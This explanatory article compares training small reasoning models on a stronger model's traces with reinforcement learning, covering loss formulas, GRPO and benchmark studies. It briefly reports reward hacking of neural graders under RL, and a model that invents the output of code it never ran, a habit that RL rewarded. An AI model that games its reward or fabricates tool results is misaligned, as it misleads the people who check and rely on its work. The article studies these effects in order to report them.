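# Training reasoning models on a stronger model's reasoning traces or by reinforcement learning

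## How do the two ways of training a reasoning model work?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often at length, before it gives an answer. Developers make them in two main ways. In distillation, a student model imitates the written working of a stronger teacher model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts problems itself, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Most arguments about which method to use depend on where the training text comes from and how much the model can learn from each piece of it.

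### From predicting text to long reasoning

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "7 × 8 =", for example, it might give 0.9 to "56" and spread the remaining 0.1 over thousands of alternatives. To write, the model draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. A base model has been trained only to predict the next token, using a very large body of text. It can continue a page of a mathematics textbook, but it has not been trained to follow instructions or work through a problem before answering.

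A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, including false starts and checks. Each token becomes input for the tokens after it, so the model can build on intermediate results and correct mistakes it has already written.

Long traces became central to the field with two releases. The first was o1, a model the American company OpenAI announced in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes how RL trained o1 to produce a long chain of thought, and reports that accuracy rose both with more RL and with more time spent on each problem. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, o1 scored 74.4% with one attempt per problem, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without long traces, scored 9.3%. The post doesn't give the training algorithm. OpenAI also hid the raw traces from users,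 partly for competitive advantage, so other developers couldn't train on them.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model DeepSeek-R1 and published the training method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes applying RL directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it on example traces, an approach usually called zero-RL. Over 10,400 training steps, the AIME score of the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew steadily longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek-R1 itself was trained in a longer sequence that alternated imitation with RL. The company released the weights of both models, so anyone could sample long traces from a strong teacher. DeepSeek itself trained six smaller models on such traces.

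### Learning from a teacher's traces

Distillation, in the sense that matters here, is a case of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to predict each token of given example texts. The quantity that training reduces, the loss, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the problem, y₁ to y_T are the teacher's tokens, and π_θ is the probability that the student, with parameters θ, assigns to the teacher's next token given the problem and all the teacher's earlier tokens. Suppose the student assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to the three tokens of a fragment. With natural logarithms, their losses are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, for a total of 3.10. Most of the loss comes from the token with the lowest probability, and training pushes that probability up most strongly.

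*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines the target text as the reasoning trace followed by the answer, so the loss covers both. The average mathematics example in DeepSeek's training set was 6,094 tokens long, and the answer might take up five of them, so almost all the tokens the student learns to predict are part of the trace.

Developers usually collect problems with known answers, sample several traces for each from the teacher, discard the traces that end in a wrong answer, and fine-tune the student on the rest. DeepSeek gathered about 600,000 reasoning examples this way from an intermediate version of R1. It also dropped traces that mixed languages or were hard to read, and added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks. It then trained students of 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters on the whole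 set, going through it two or three times. It did not train them with RL afterwards, although *DeepSeek-R1* says that RL could have improved them substantially.

The filter checks only the final answer, so a trace that reaches the right answer through a faulty step or by luck stays in the training set. The student model then learns to predict the faulty step along with the rest of the trace.

### Learning from checked answers

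The second method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), uses problems whose answers a program can check and needs no teacher. For a mathematics problem, the program returns 1 if the model's final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, it runs the model's code against test cases. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training problems because their correctness is hard to determine. It also chose not to use a neural network to grade reasoning tasks, because it had found that models under large-scale reinforcement learning learn to exploit such a grader's flaws, which is known as reward hacking.

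Training maximises the average reward over the model's own attempts:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

The notation y ∼ π_θ means that the model in training generated the attempt y. Researchers in this field call each complete attempt a "rollout" and also call the model in training the "policy".

A reward of 1 has little meaning by itself. On an easy problem it is routine, and on a hard one it is worth learning from, so RL algorithms compare each reward with a baseline. The older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network of similar size, the value model, to predict the eventual reward from a partly written attempt. That prediction is especially difficult for long traces, as *DeepSeek-R1* points out, because the model may later retract what it wrote earlier. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper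 alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which dispenses with the value model. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same problem and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. The advantage of rollout i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If two of eight rollouts are correct, the rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58, so the eight advantages add up to zero. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the general rule that a correct rollout's advantage is the square root of the ratio of wrong rollouts to correct ones. Correct rollouts therefore get a larger advantage when they are rarer, whether their reasoning was sound or lucky.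 A single success among eight would get +2.65, while each of six successes would get only +0.58.

What the advantage does becomes clear from the direction in which training moves the parameters. Leaving aside two safeguards described below, that direction is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

SFT follows the same gradient of the log-probability, so learning from a correct rollout in the example amounts to fine-tuning on that rollout with a weight of 1.73. A wrong rollout gets a negative weight and becomes less likely. Every token in a rollout gets the same weight. If a 6,000-token trace fails because of a mistake near the end, training also makes the 5,900 sensible tokens less likely. Training separates good steps from bad only by averaging over many rollouts.

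The first safeguard is clipping, which limits how much any one update can gain by changing the probability of a rollout. The second is a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek kept this penalty very small and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps. At each training step, it sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 problems. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes GRPO's tendency to need many rollouts per problem to the fact that it calculates the advantage entirely by comparing them.

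### When every attempt fails

If all eight rollouts are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the update gives the model no information about how to solve the problem. A penalty for drift still acts, but it only pulls the model back towards its reference copy. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a real case with a model that could run code. Four of the eight rollouts used up their 8,192 tokens without running any code, and a fifth broke off after one failed call. The other three ran code until they reached the turn limit and settled on an algorithm with a flawed design. These three had made more progress than the rest, but GRPO gave all eight an advantage of zero, so the gradient was exactly zero.

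How often this happens depends on the model's success rate p. In a group of n rollouts the probability of at least one right and one wrong answer is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

*DRIFT* (2026) uses this formula to identify the problems on which GRPO works reliably. At success rates between 20% and 80%, at least 83.2% of groups of eight give a signal. Outside that range the share falls quickly, to about 8% at a success rate of 1% and less than 1% at a success rate of 0.1%. Problems that the model always solves give no signal either. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as a natural curriculum, since learning concentrates on problems at the edge of the model's ability. This requires a training set with enough such problems. A hard problem set may contain very few for a weak model, and then training hardly starts.

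Some measurements fit this account. In *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), a model under ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of the hard problems at least once in 16 attempts. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that checkpoints with a larger share of problems with no correct rollout tended strongly to have lower relative test performance (r = −0.86). This correlation doesn't establish that missing signal causes the lower performance, because a model that is worse for any other reason will also fail on more problems. DeepSeek's early trials are also suggestive, since RL on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter model consistently failed to bring meaningful gains on AIME. But missing signal may have been only part of the trouble, because the symptom that *DeepSeek-R1* describes is repetition as the traces grew longer. The same report also includes another 7-billion-parameter model,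 specialised in mathematics, that did improve under RL.

*EP-GRPO* (2026) finds that groups with identical rewards are most common early in training and on very hard tasks, and it lists several remedies. One of them, a GRPO variant named DAPO, detects these groups and resamples. This keeps the updates informative, but the model still learns nothing from a problem it never solves. In distillation, a teacher's trace gives the student something to learn at every token, even on a problem the student would repeatedly fail to solve.

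### Whose text the model trains on

Training is on-policy when the model being trained generates the text, and off-policy when the text comes from another source. Distillation on a teacher's traces is off-policy, while RL is on-policy or very nearly so. DeepSeek sampled 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 batches for training, so by the last batch the model had changed slightly since generating them. Clipping is used largely to prevent this small mismatch from harming training.

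Off-policy training has a weakness that Yu and colleagues call exposure bias. During training, the student always predicts the next token of a text that the teacher has written so far. In use, it must continue its own text, including any mistakes, something it has not practiced doing. If one token in a thousand, on average, departs from anything the teacher would write, a 6,000-token trace will almost certainly contain at least one departure. What happens next depends on whether the student has learned to recover. On-policy training exposes the model to its own mistakes from the start, but the model must generate fresh text throughout training. On-policy distillation combines the two approaches by having the student write the text and the teacher score every token.

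### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The two methods also pull differently on a model that cannot copy everything. The tool for describing this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{x} P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is zero when the distributions P and Q are identical, and swapping them can change its value. Forward KL is KL(teacher‖student), and reverse KL is KL(student‖teacher).

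Suppose a teacher solves a problem by algebra 49.5% of the time, solves it by geometry another 49.5%, and writes a muddle of both in the remaining 1%. If a student matched these probabilities, the divergence between the two would be zero in either direction. But suppose the student is too limited to match them, and must either spread its probability evenly over all three outcomes or put 98% on algebra and 1% on each of the others.

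| Student | Algebra | Muddle | Geometry | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (for comparison) | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Concentrated | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL is lower for the spread student and reverse KL is lower for the concentrated one, because the weights P(x) come from different models. Forward KL weights each outcome by the teacher's probability. The teacher uses geometry half the time, so neglecting it adds 0.495 × log(0.495/0.01) ≈ 1.93 to the concentrated student's forward KL. Reverse KL weights each outcome by the student's probability. Geometry hardly affects the concentrated student's reverse KL, because that student almost never uses it. The spread student writes muddles a third of the time, which the teacher avoids, and this adds 0.333 × log(0.333/0.01) ≈ 1.17 to its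 reverse KL.

Averaged over many teacher traces, the SFT loss equals the forward KL plus a constant that depends only on the teacher (or, after filtering, on the teacher's correct traces). SFT therefore pushes a small student to cover everything the teacher does, including what the student cannot do well. The drift penalty in GRPO is a reverse KL, with the model in training first and the reference copy second. The reward does not depend on coverage, so a model that always solves the problem by algebra gets the same reward as one that can also solve it another way.

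### The tests

Four benchmarks recur in the comparisons between the two methods.

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, sets hard problems for talented school students, and each answer is a number.
- MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition mathematics problems in five levels of difficulty, easier on the whole than AIME.
- GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.
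- LiveCodeBench collects new programming problems from online contests over time, and a solution counts if it passes the test cases.

The usual score is pass@1, the probability that the model solves a problem in a single attempt. Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k attempts. Because a model samples its tokens at random, one attempt per problem would give a noisy estimate, so evaluators average over many. DeepSeek used 64 attempts per problem for AIME and GPQA Diamond, 16 for MATH-500 and 8 for LiveCodeBench. Averaging reduces the noise from sampling, but not the noise from having few problems. An AIME paper has just 15, so a single problem that happens to suit one model can shift its score by almost seven points.

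## Which makes a small model reason better, a stronger model's traces or its own reinforcement learning?

In November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) described a shortcut to similar results in the second part of *O1 Replication Journey*. They prompted OpenAI's models for long solutions to olympiad-level problems and fine-tuned a student on tens of thousands of these solutions. The student was Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model from the openly released Qwen family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. It solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems of 2024, while o1-preview, an early version of o1, solved 12. They therefore claimed in the subtitle to have surpassed o1-preview.

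A lead of one problem in 30 is weak evidence, since at these success rates chance could easily shift a score by two or three problems. Comparing the student with its teacher is more informative. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) points out that the traces came from o1-mini, which solved 21 of the 30. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1-mini's reasoning, so the researchers prompted the model to expand its summaries and trained the student to imitate these reconstructions. On MATH-500 the student again scored between the two OpenAI models, with 87.2% against 85.5% for o1-preview and 90.0% for o1-mini. Huang and colleagues warned that the teacher's ability limits how good the student can become. They trained nothing with RL for comparison, so their result shows that imitation is quick and fairly effective, but not whether RL would have done better.

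### DeepSeek's test at 32 billion parameters

DeepSeek ran the missing comparison two months later. It took Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters (32B for short), and trained it with RL on mathematics, programming and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. It also fine-tuned a 32B Qwen model on the 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores, in per cent:

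| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, majority of 64 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B after RL | 47.0 | 60.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| 32B after distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0 | 60.0 | 90.6 | 54.5 | 41.9 |

RL brought the base model level with QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's reasoning model of the same size, but distillation did better on every test. The majority column gives the score for the most common answer among 64 attempts, which usually helps a model whose mistakes vary. The RL model reached 60.0% by that measure, still below the 72.6% that the distilled model got in single attempts.

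The lead ranges from 25.6 points on AIME to 2.7 on MATH-500, where the RL model already solved more than 90% of the problems. A comparison on MATH-500 alone would have made the two methods look nearly equal.

By late 2024 the web held examples of o1-style reasoning, and a base model that had read some of them might need only a little RL to reproduce them. To rule this out, DeepSeek did a second run with Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1. After about 10,000 updates, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. RL can therefore improve a small model's reasoning without long traces to copy. It is still unclear what else Qwen models learn in pre-training, but this one could not have learned from o1's traces. DeepSeek's distilled 7B model scored much higher, 55.5% on AIME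 2024, although its newer Qwen base probably accounts for part of the difference.

DeepSeek concluded that RL on a small model takes enormous computing power and may still not work as well as distillation. But it added that going beyond human intelligence may require stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

### The teacher had learned by RL

R1, the teacher, was itself trained with RL. DeepSeek started from a 671B base model, fine-tuned it on a few thousand example traces, applied RL, fine-tuned it again on filtered outputs, and finished with another 1,700 steps of RL. The finished model scored 79.8% on AIME 2024. Both sides of the experiment therefore depend on RL. One small model learned from the traces of a very large model trained with RL, and the other was trained with RL directly.

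DeepSeek's figures show the effect of the base model. RL without any example traces took the 671B model to 77.9% on AIME 2024 and the 32B model to 47.0%. The runs differed in more than size, but a gap of 31 points suggests that the larger model started with much more ability for RL to build on. Fine-tuning the 32B model on R1's traces instead closed most of that gap.

*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) offers a theoretical counterpart, analysing a simplified search task in which a model has to learn when to backtrack. Ordinary SFT can leave the model needing exponentially more computation to finish a problem. SFT on traces from a model already trained with RL avoids this and gives guarantees similar to RL's, because those traces contain the backtracking. The proof supports the idea that traces can pass on what a model learned through RL, but it gives little indication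 of how large the benefit should be for a real language model, since it concerns a stylised process in which each step depends only on the one before.

For a developer choosing a method, how R1 was trained may not matter, since someone else has already paid for it. But these scores cannot support the broader claim that imitation beats RL, because R1 was itself trained with RL.

### Nine hundred and twenty traces

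In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a student on 920 examples, compared with the 800,000 DeepSeek used. They sampled one R1 solution to every AIME problem from 1983 to 2023, kept the wrong answers (about 15% of the total), and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the set for five passes. They then compared this student with three zero-RL models that other groups had trained from the same base: DAPO-32B, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B (ORZ) and SimpleRL-Zoo-32B (SimpleRL). In the table below, scores are averages over 32 attempts per problem for AIME and HMMT (an American school competition with 30 hard problems) and over 8 for the other tests.

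| | 920 R1 traces | DAPO | ORZ | SimpleRL | Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 920 | 17,000 | 57,000 | 8,000 | – |
| AIME 2024 | 61.2 | 50.6 | 41.9 | 27.3 | 16.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 50.0 | 32.9 | 33.3 | 10.2 | 8.3 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 34.6 | 13.8 | 20.9 | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 60.0 | 48.7 | 57.7 | 48.4 | 34.9 |
| MATH-500 | 93.8 | 68.0 | 90.7 | 89.2 | 70.1 |
| Tokens per answer, AIME 2024 | 13,975 | 7,916 | 10,174 | 1,182 | 1,148 |

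The student trained on traces scored highest on every test. Training on just 100 traces was enough for it to beat all three RL models on AIME 2025. So few examples can hardly teach much new mathematics, and Hu and colleagues attribute the gain to the student's habit of questioning an approach and trying others.

Training on past AIME problems may have helped the student on new ones, but the training sets of some zero-RL models also include past AIME problems, and the student led by a wide margin on HMMT too. A more serious limitation is that Hu and colleagues did not train the RL models. The three runs differ in data, prompts and length limits, so this is a comparison with the best public models of the time, not a controlled experiment.

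DAPO, the GRPO variant that resamples groups with identical rewards, is the strongest RL method among them. It scored 50.6% on AIME 2024, slightly above the 47.0% that DeepSeek's own RL achieved from the same base model but still far below the 72.6% of DeepSeek's distilled model. On AIME 2025, DAPO solved 51.7% of the problems at least once in eight attempts, about the same share that the model distilled from R1 solved in one.

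The two methods differ even more in training compute than in scores. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the study, reports that distillation took under three hours on at most 16 data-centre GPUs (under 48 GPU-hours), while a typical 32B zero-RL run takes more than 48 hours on more than 64 (over 3,000 GPU-hours). The distillation figure leaves out the compute used to train R1. Part of the saving is also lost when the model is used, because the student wrote 1.8 times as many tokens per AIME problem as DAPO.

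### Mistral's dissent

Mistral got a different result in June 2025. At 24B, it compared RL with SFT on traces from its larger model, Magistral Medium, and the two methods' average scores were within about two points of each other. Mistral had trained Magistral Medium from Mistral Medium 3 with RL alone, using no traces from earlier reasoning models. *Magistral* (2025) presents the project partly as a correction to earlier work on whether RL can match a distilled baseline in small models.

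Mistral's result conflicts with DeepSeek's less than it seems to. Mistral's teacher was the next model up in its own range, trained with the same recipe, while DeepSeek's teacher, R1, had 21 times as many parameters as its student. Mistral also put unusual effort into its RL. It dropped the penalty for drifting from the reference model, let rare tokens gain probability faster than standard clipping allows, and removed every group of rollouts with identical rewards.

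Mistral filtered the questions just as strictly. Of 699,000 mathematics problems, 501,000 passed a check that their answers were complete and verifiable, and 38,000 of those also passed a difficulty check. For the difficulty check, Mistral sampled 16 solutions per problem and removed the problems that were too easy or that no attempt solved. It did this twice because the model used in the first round was too weak, and relying on it alone would have excluded many hard but solvable problems. For the second round, Mistral trained a 24B model on the first selection and used it to grade the whole collection again.

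### RL ahead on the same questions

All these comparisons used different training problems for the two methods, a much larger teacher, or both. In September 2026, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues at the University of Oxford published *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, which used the same questions for both methods. They applied both methods to each of eight base models from the Qwen, Meta Llama and Google Gemma families. For distillation, a teacher wrote one answer to each question and the student trained on the answers once. The teacher was Qwen2.5-14B after RL, except for the smallest student, which had a 1.5B teacher.

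The tests were MATH-500, Minerva Math, which is of similar difficulty, and GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. These are the average scores in per cent:

| Base model | Before training | Distillation | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0 | 80.1 | 82.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.2 | 84.7 | 79.3 |
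| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1 | 36.6 | 64.7 |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 |

RL beat distillation in seven of eight cases, usually by one to five points. Distillation followed by RL did better still where the group had the resources to try it. In the exception, the model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which tends to answer by writing Python code it cannot run and making up the output. The made-up output is often right, so RL reinforced the habit. The teacher's answers contained no code, so imitating them removed it.

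Javaheri and colleagues expected distillation to win, since a teacher's text carries far more information than a single right-or-wrong mark. Their explanation for the opposite result starts from an imaginary perfect teacher p\* that strongly prefers correct answers, with p\*(y) proportional to exp(r(y)/β). Here r is the reward and β a positive number. The reverse KL divergence from the student π to this teacher is

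$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p^*) = -\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - H(\pi) + \text{constant}$$

where H, the entropy, measures how widely the student spreads its probability. Making this divergence small is the same as maximising the reward plus a bonus of β times the entropy, which is a common form of RL. So RL, like reverse KL, lets the student concentrate on a few correct answers, while SFT spreads a weak student's probability more widely, and some of it falls on wrong ones.

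This explanation is plausible for small differences, but it can't be the main one, because the same mathematics applies to DeepSeek's experiment, where SFT scored 25 points higher than RL on AIME.

### How much the length limit matters

Much of the conflict comes from differences between the traces used in each study. R1's traces run to thousands of tokens and often reconsider earlier steps. The Oxford teacher belongs to the same series of RL models as SimpleRL-32B, which wrote 1,182 tokens per AIME problem in tests by Hu and colleagues, barely more than the base model's 1,148. A student of such a teacher sees tidy worked solutions and few examples of a long search. When Hu and colleagues replaced R1 with GPT-4o, which doesn't search at all, the student scored 12.5% on AIME 2024, below the base model's 16.8%. With QwQ-32B, a reasoning model no larger than the student, it scored 66.7%, above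 the 61.2% it had reached with R1. So a teacher doesn't have to be larger than its student, but for problems like these it does have to reason at length.

Javaheri and colleagues did try such teachers, and found the reverse:

| Teacher of Qwen2.5-7B | Student's average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B after RL | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B after RL | 80.1 |
| A 14B student of R1 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.4 |

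A student trained on traces from Qwen3-14B, a newer reasoning model, did worse than the untrained base model at 70.0%. The group takes its experiments with teachers as a sign that students may struggle to learn from much more capable models. That may be part of the reason, but all its evaluations also limited answers to 2,048 tokens. Hu and colleagues allowed 32,768, and the student of R1 in their study used 4,239 on an average MATH-500 problem. A student that has learned to write at such length will often reach the 2,048-token limit before it gives an answer. The scores by test are consistent with this, since the student of Qwen3-14B still got 83.5% on the easy GSM8K but only 41.5% on Minerva Math and 38.2% on MATH-500, where answers run longer. Nobody has repeated the test with a higher limit, so it is unknown how much of the loss comes from truncation.

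The length limit is a fair condition for someone who needs short answers, and in that case long traces are the wrong thing to imitate. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one teacher answer the same prompts with and without its reasoning mode. The traces were 5 to 20 times longer than the plain answers. On open-ended mathematics questions, a 14B student trained on mathematical traces scored 81.3%, against 66.3% for one trained on plain answers, but a 0.5B student did worse with traces, at 9.2% against 14.5%. The study did not include RL models, but it suggests that the smallest students in the Oxford comparison would have gained little from a teacher like R1, whatever the length limit.

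### Easy tests, strong teachers

The Oxford group's results also lean towards RL because its tests were relatively easy. The group used only MATH-500 and material of similar or lower difficulty, and distillation's lead shrinks on easier problems. This happened both in DeepSeek's experiment and in the table from Hu and colleagues, where the student of R1 beat ORZ by 19.3 points on AIME 2024 but only 3.1 on MATH-500.

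On easy tests, small differences in marking can also decide which model ranks higher. Javaheri and colleagues also compared DAPO-32B with a 32B student of R1, and DAPO won by 93.6% to 91.4% on average. They measured DAPO at 91.6% on MATH-500, where Hu and colleagues had measured the same model at 68.0%. DAPO's training problems all had whole-number answers, and the model sometimes derives a correct fraction and then converts it into an integer at the very end, so its score probably depends a good deal on which part of the output the marking program reads. A two-point lead means little when two measurements of the same model on the same test differ by about 24 points. AIME is the safer test for this model because its answers are always whole numbers, and DAPO trailed on it.

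The teacher's strength also matters, because distillation can beat a student's own RL only if the teacher is already well above the level that RL would reach. When Qwen2.5-7B learned from a copy of itself that had been through RL, it reached 80.4%, slightly below the copy's 82.2%. That is about the best one could expect, since even a perfect imitator would only match its teacher. DeepSeek's teacher was well ahead, scoring 79.8% on AIME 2024 against 47.0% for the student trained with RL.

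A strong teacher is not always enough for distillation to beat RL, however. Llama-3.1-8B reached 64.7% with RL but only 36.6% with distillation, although its 14B teacher was presumably at least as good as the 7B model that scored 82.2%. The most likely reason is the amount of training. The student saw each of roughly 8,000 answers once, while RL kept generating and marking new attempts at the same questions. DeepSeek distilled R1 into a Llama model of the same size with 800,000 examples, and that student scored 89.1% on MATH-500. The Oxford students of this size scored 24.2% after distillation and 59.0% after RL. The token limits differ, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but DeepSeek's student beat the RL model by 30 points, which leaves little doubt that distillation can do far more for this model than one pass over 8,000 short answers did. More training was not enough in every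 case, though. The Oxford group tried up to five passes and up to eight answers per question with Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the distilled model never caught up with RL.

### Which reinforcement learning?

RL training varies as widely as training on traces. The three zero-RL models that Hu and colleagues tested share a base model, but their AIME 2024 scores span 23 points, nearly as much as the gap between the two methods in DeepSeek's experiment. On the easier Oxford tests, SimpleRL-32B averaged 85.1%, the model trained on R1's traces 91.4% and DAPO 93.6%, so whether RL beats traces depends on which RL model is compared. Javaheri and colleagues suspect that SimpleRL-32B did badly because its training questions, the same ones used for 7B models, were too easy for it.

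Questions can also be too hard. DeepSeek's early 7B and 16B models made no real progress on AIME under RL, while RL improved every model in the Oxford study, down to 0.5B. The Oxford group gave its weaker models questions of medium difficulty and kept the harder set for the stronger ones. Small models can evidently learn from their own attempts if they succeed often enough. In the 32B experiments, though, even good RL recipes left models well short of one trained on R1's traces on competition problems. RL nearly tied with distillation in Mistral's experiment, but the teacher there was much closer to its student.

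## What does a student learn from reasoning traces, and when does it fail to learn?

Two years before Hu and colleagues got large gains from 920 traces, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, warned in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that imitating a stronger model mostly produces an illusion of quality. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, most of them from conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers then compared pairs of answers, one from ChatGPT and one from an imitator, without being told which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

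However, the imitators did no better than their base models on tests of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, and sometimes did worse. Training on more conversations didn't help, but starting from a larger base model did. When asked how one RL algorithm improves on another, the best imitator copied ChatGPT's layout (an overview, a list of differences and a summary) but got the content completely wrong. Crowd workers without the relevant expertise could easily miss such errors.

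The group had more success when it trained a model on 6,000 question-and-answer pairs, all factual questions of the sort people look up in Wikipedia. The model's accuracy on such questions quickly approached ChatGPT's. Imitation could evidently teach a narrow skill, but a modest set of conversations couldn't supply everything else that ChatGPT had learned in pre-training.

Reasoning traces are more promising to imitate. A student can't learn a missing fact by copying the tone of a confident answer, but it can solve more problems with the facts it has if it learns to work in steps and check them. It also helps that base models now know far more mathematics. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta trained Llama 2 on 1.8 trillion tokens in total, and Llama 3 on 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning alone.

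### A thousand examples

Two groups tested early in 2025 how few traces are enough. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of the 32B Qwen model.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a trace for each. They removed badly formatted examples, then every question that a 7B or 32B Qwen model could answer. They drew questions across 50 subject areas from the remaining 24,496, favouring those with long traces, until they had 1,000, including 384 taken directly from sources they trusted. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 data-centre GPUs.

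Ye and colleagues selected their data even more strictly. They began with tens of millions of problems, dropped those that a 7B mathematics model solved in a few attempts, and kept only problems on which R1 and other strong reasoning models often failed. After they balanced the topics, 817 problems remained. For these, they chose correct solutions, written by people and models, that explained the difficult steps at length and checked intermediate results often.

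| | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, before training | – | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1, after training | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| LIMO, before training | – | 16.5 | 79.4 | 48.0 |
| LIMO, after training | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 | 66.7 |

Budget forcing controls how long the model reasons. When s1 is about to end its reasoning, the program running it replaces the end marker with the word "Wait", and the model often then finds its own mistake. The two studies' AIME scores aren't closely comparable, since they differ by ten points even for the starting model. Muennighoff and colleagues made one attempt per problem, while Ye and colleagues averaged the results of 16.

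Both groups conclude that the model could already reason and that the traces only activated this ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) repeats this interpretation. Ye and colleagues tested it by training an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It scored only 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH-500, lower than the newer model had scored before training on the traces. The main difference between the two models is the quality of their pre-training data, especially in mathematics and code. This result agrees with the Berkeley group's advice in 2023 to invest in better base models. It doesn't prove that the newer model learned nothing from the traces, because a model with more background knowledge also learns new things more easily.

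It is less clear how much careful selection matters. In the s1 study, 1,000 examples picked at random gave 36.7% on AIME, and 1,000 picked only for variety gave 26.7%, no better than the starting model. Much of the benefit of selection seems to come from choosing hard problems. Ye and colleagues had R1 solve three sets of 500 problems and found that a student trained on past AIME problems scored 51.5% on AIME 2024, about 16 points more than one trained on easy problems. Hu and colleagues used every past AIME problem with one R1 solution each and reached 50.0% on AIME 2025, while GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), the project's code page, gives 44.6% for the student trained on the 817 selected examples. The two groups tested their models separately, and Hu and colleagues trained on problems from the same competition, but it's hard to see much benefit in LIMO's filtering beyond the choice of hard problems.

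### Do more examples still help?

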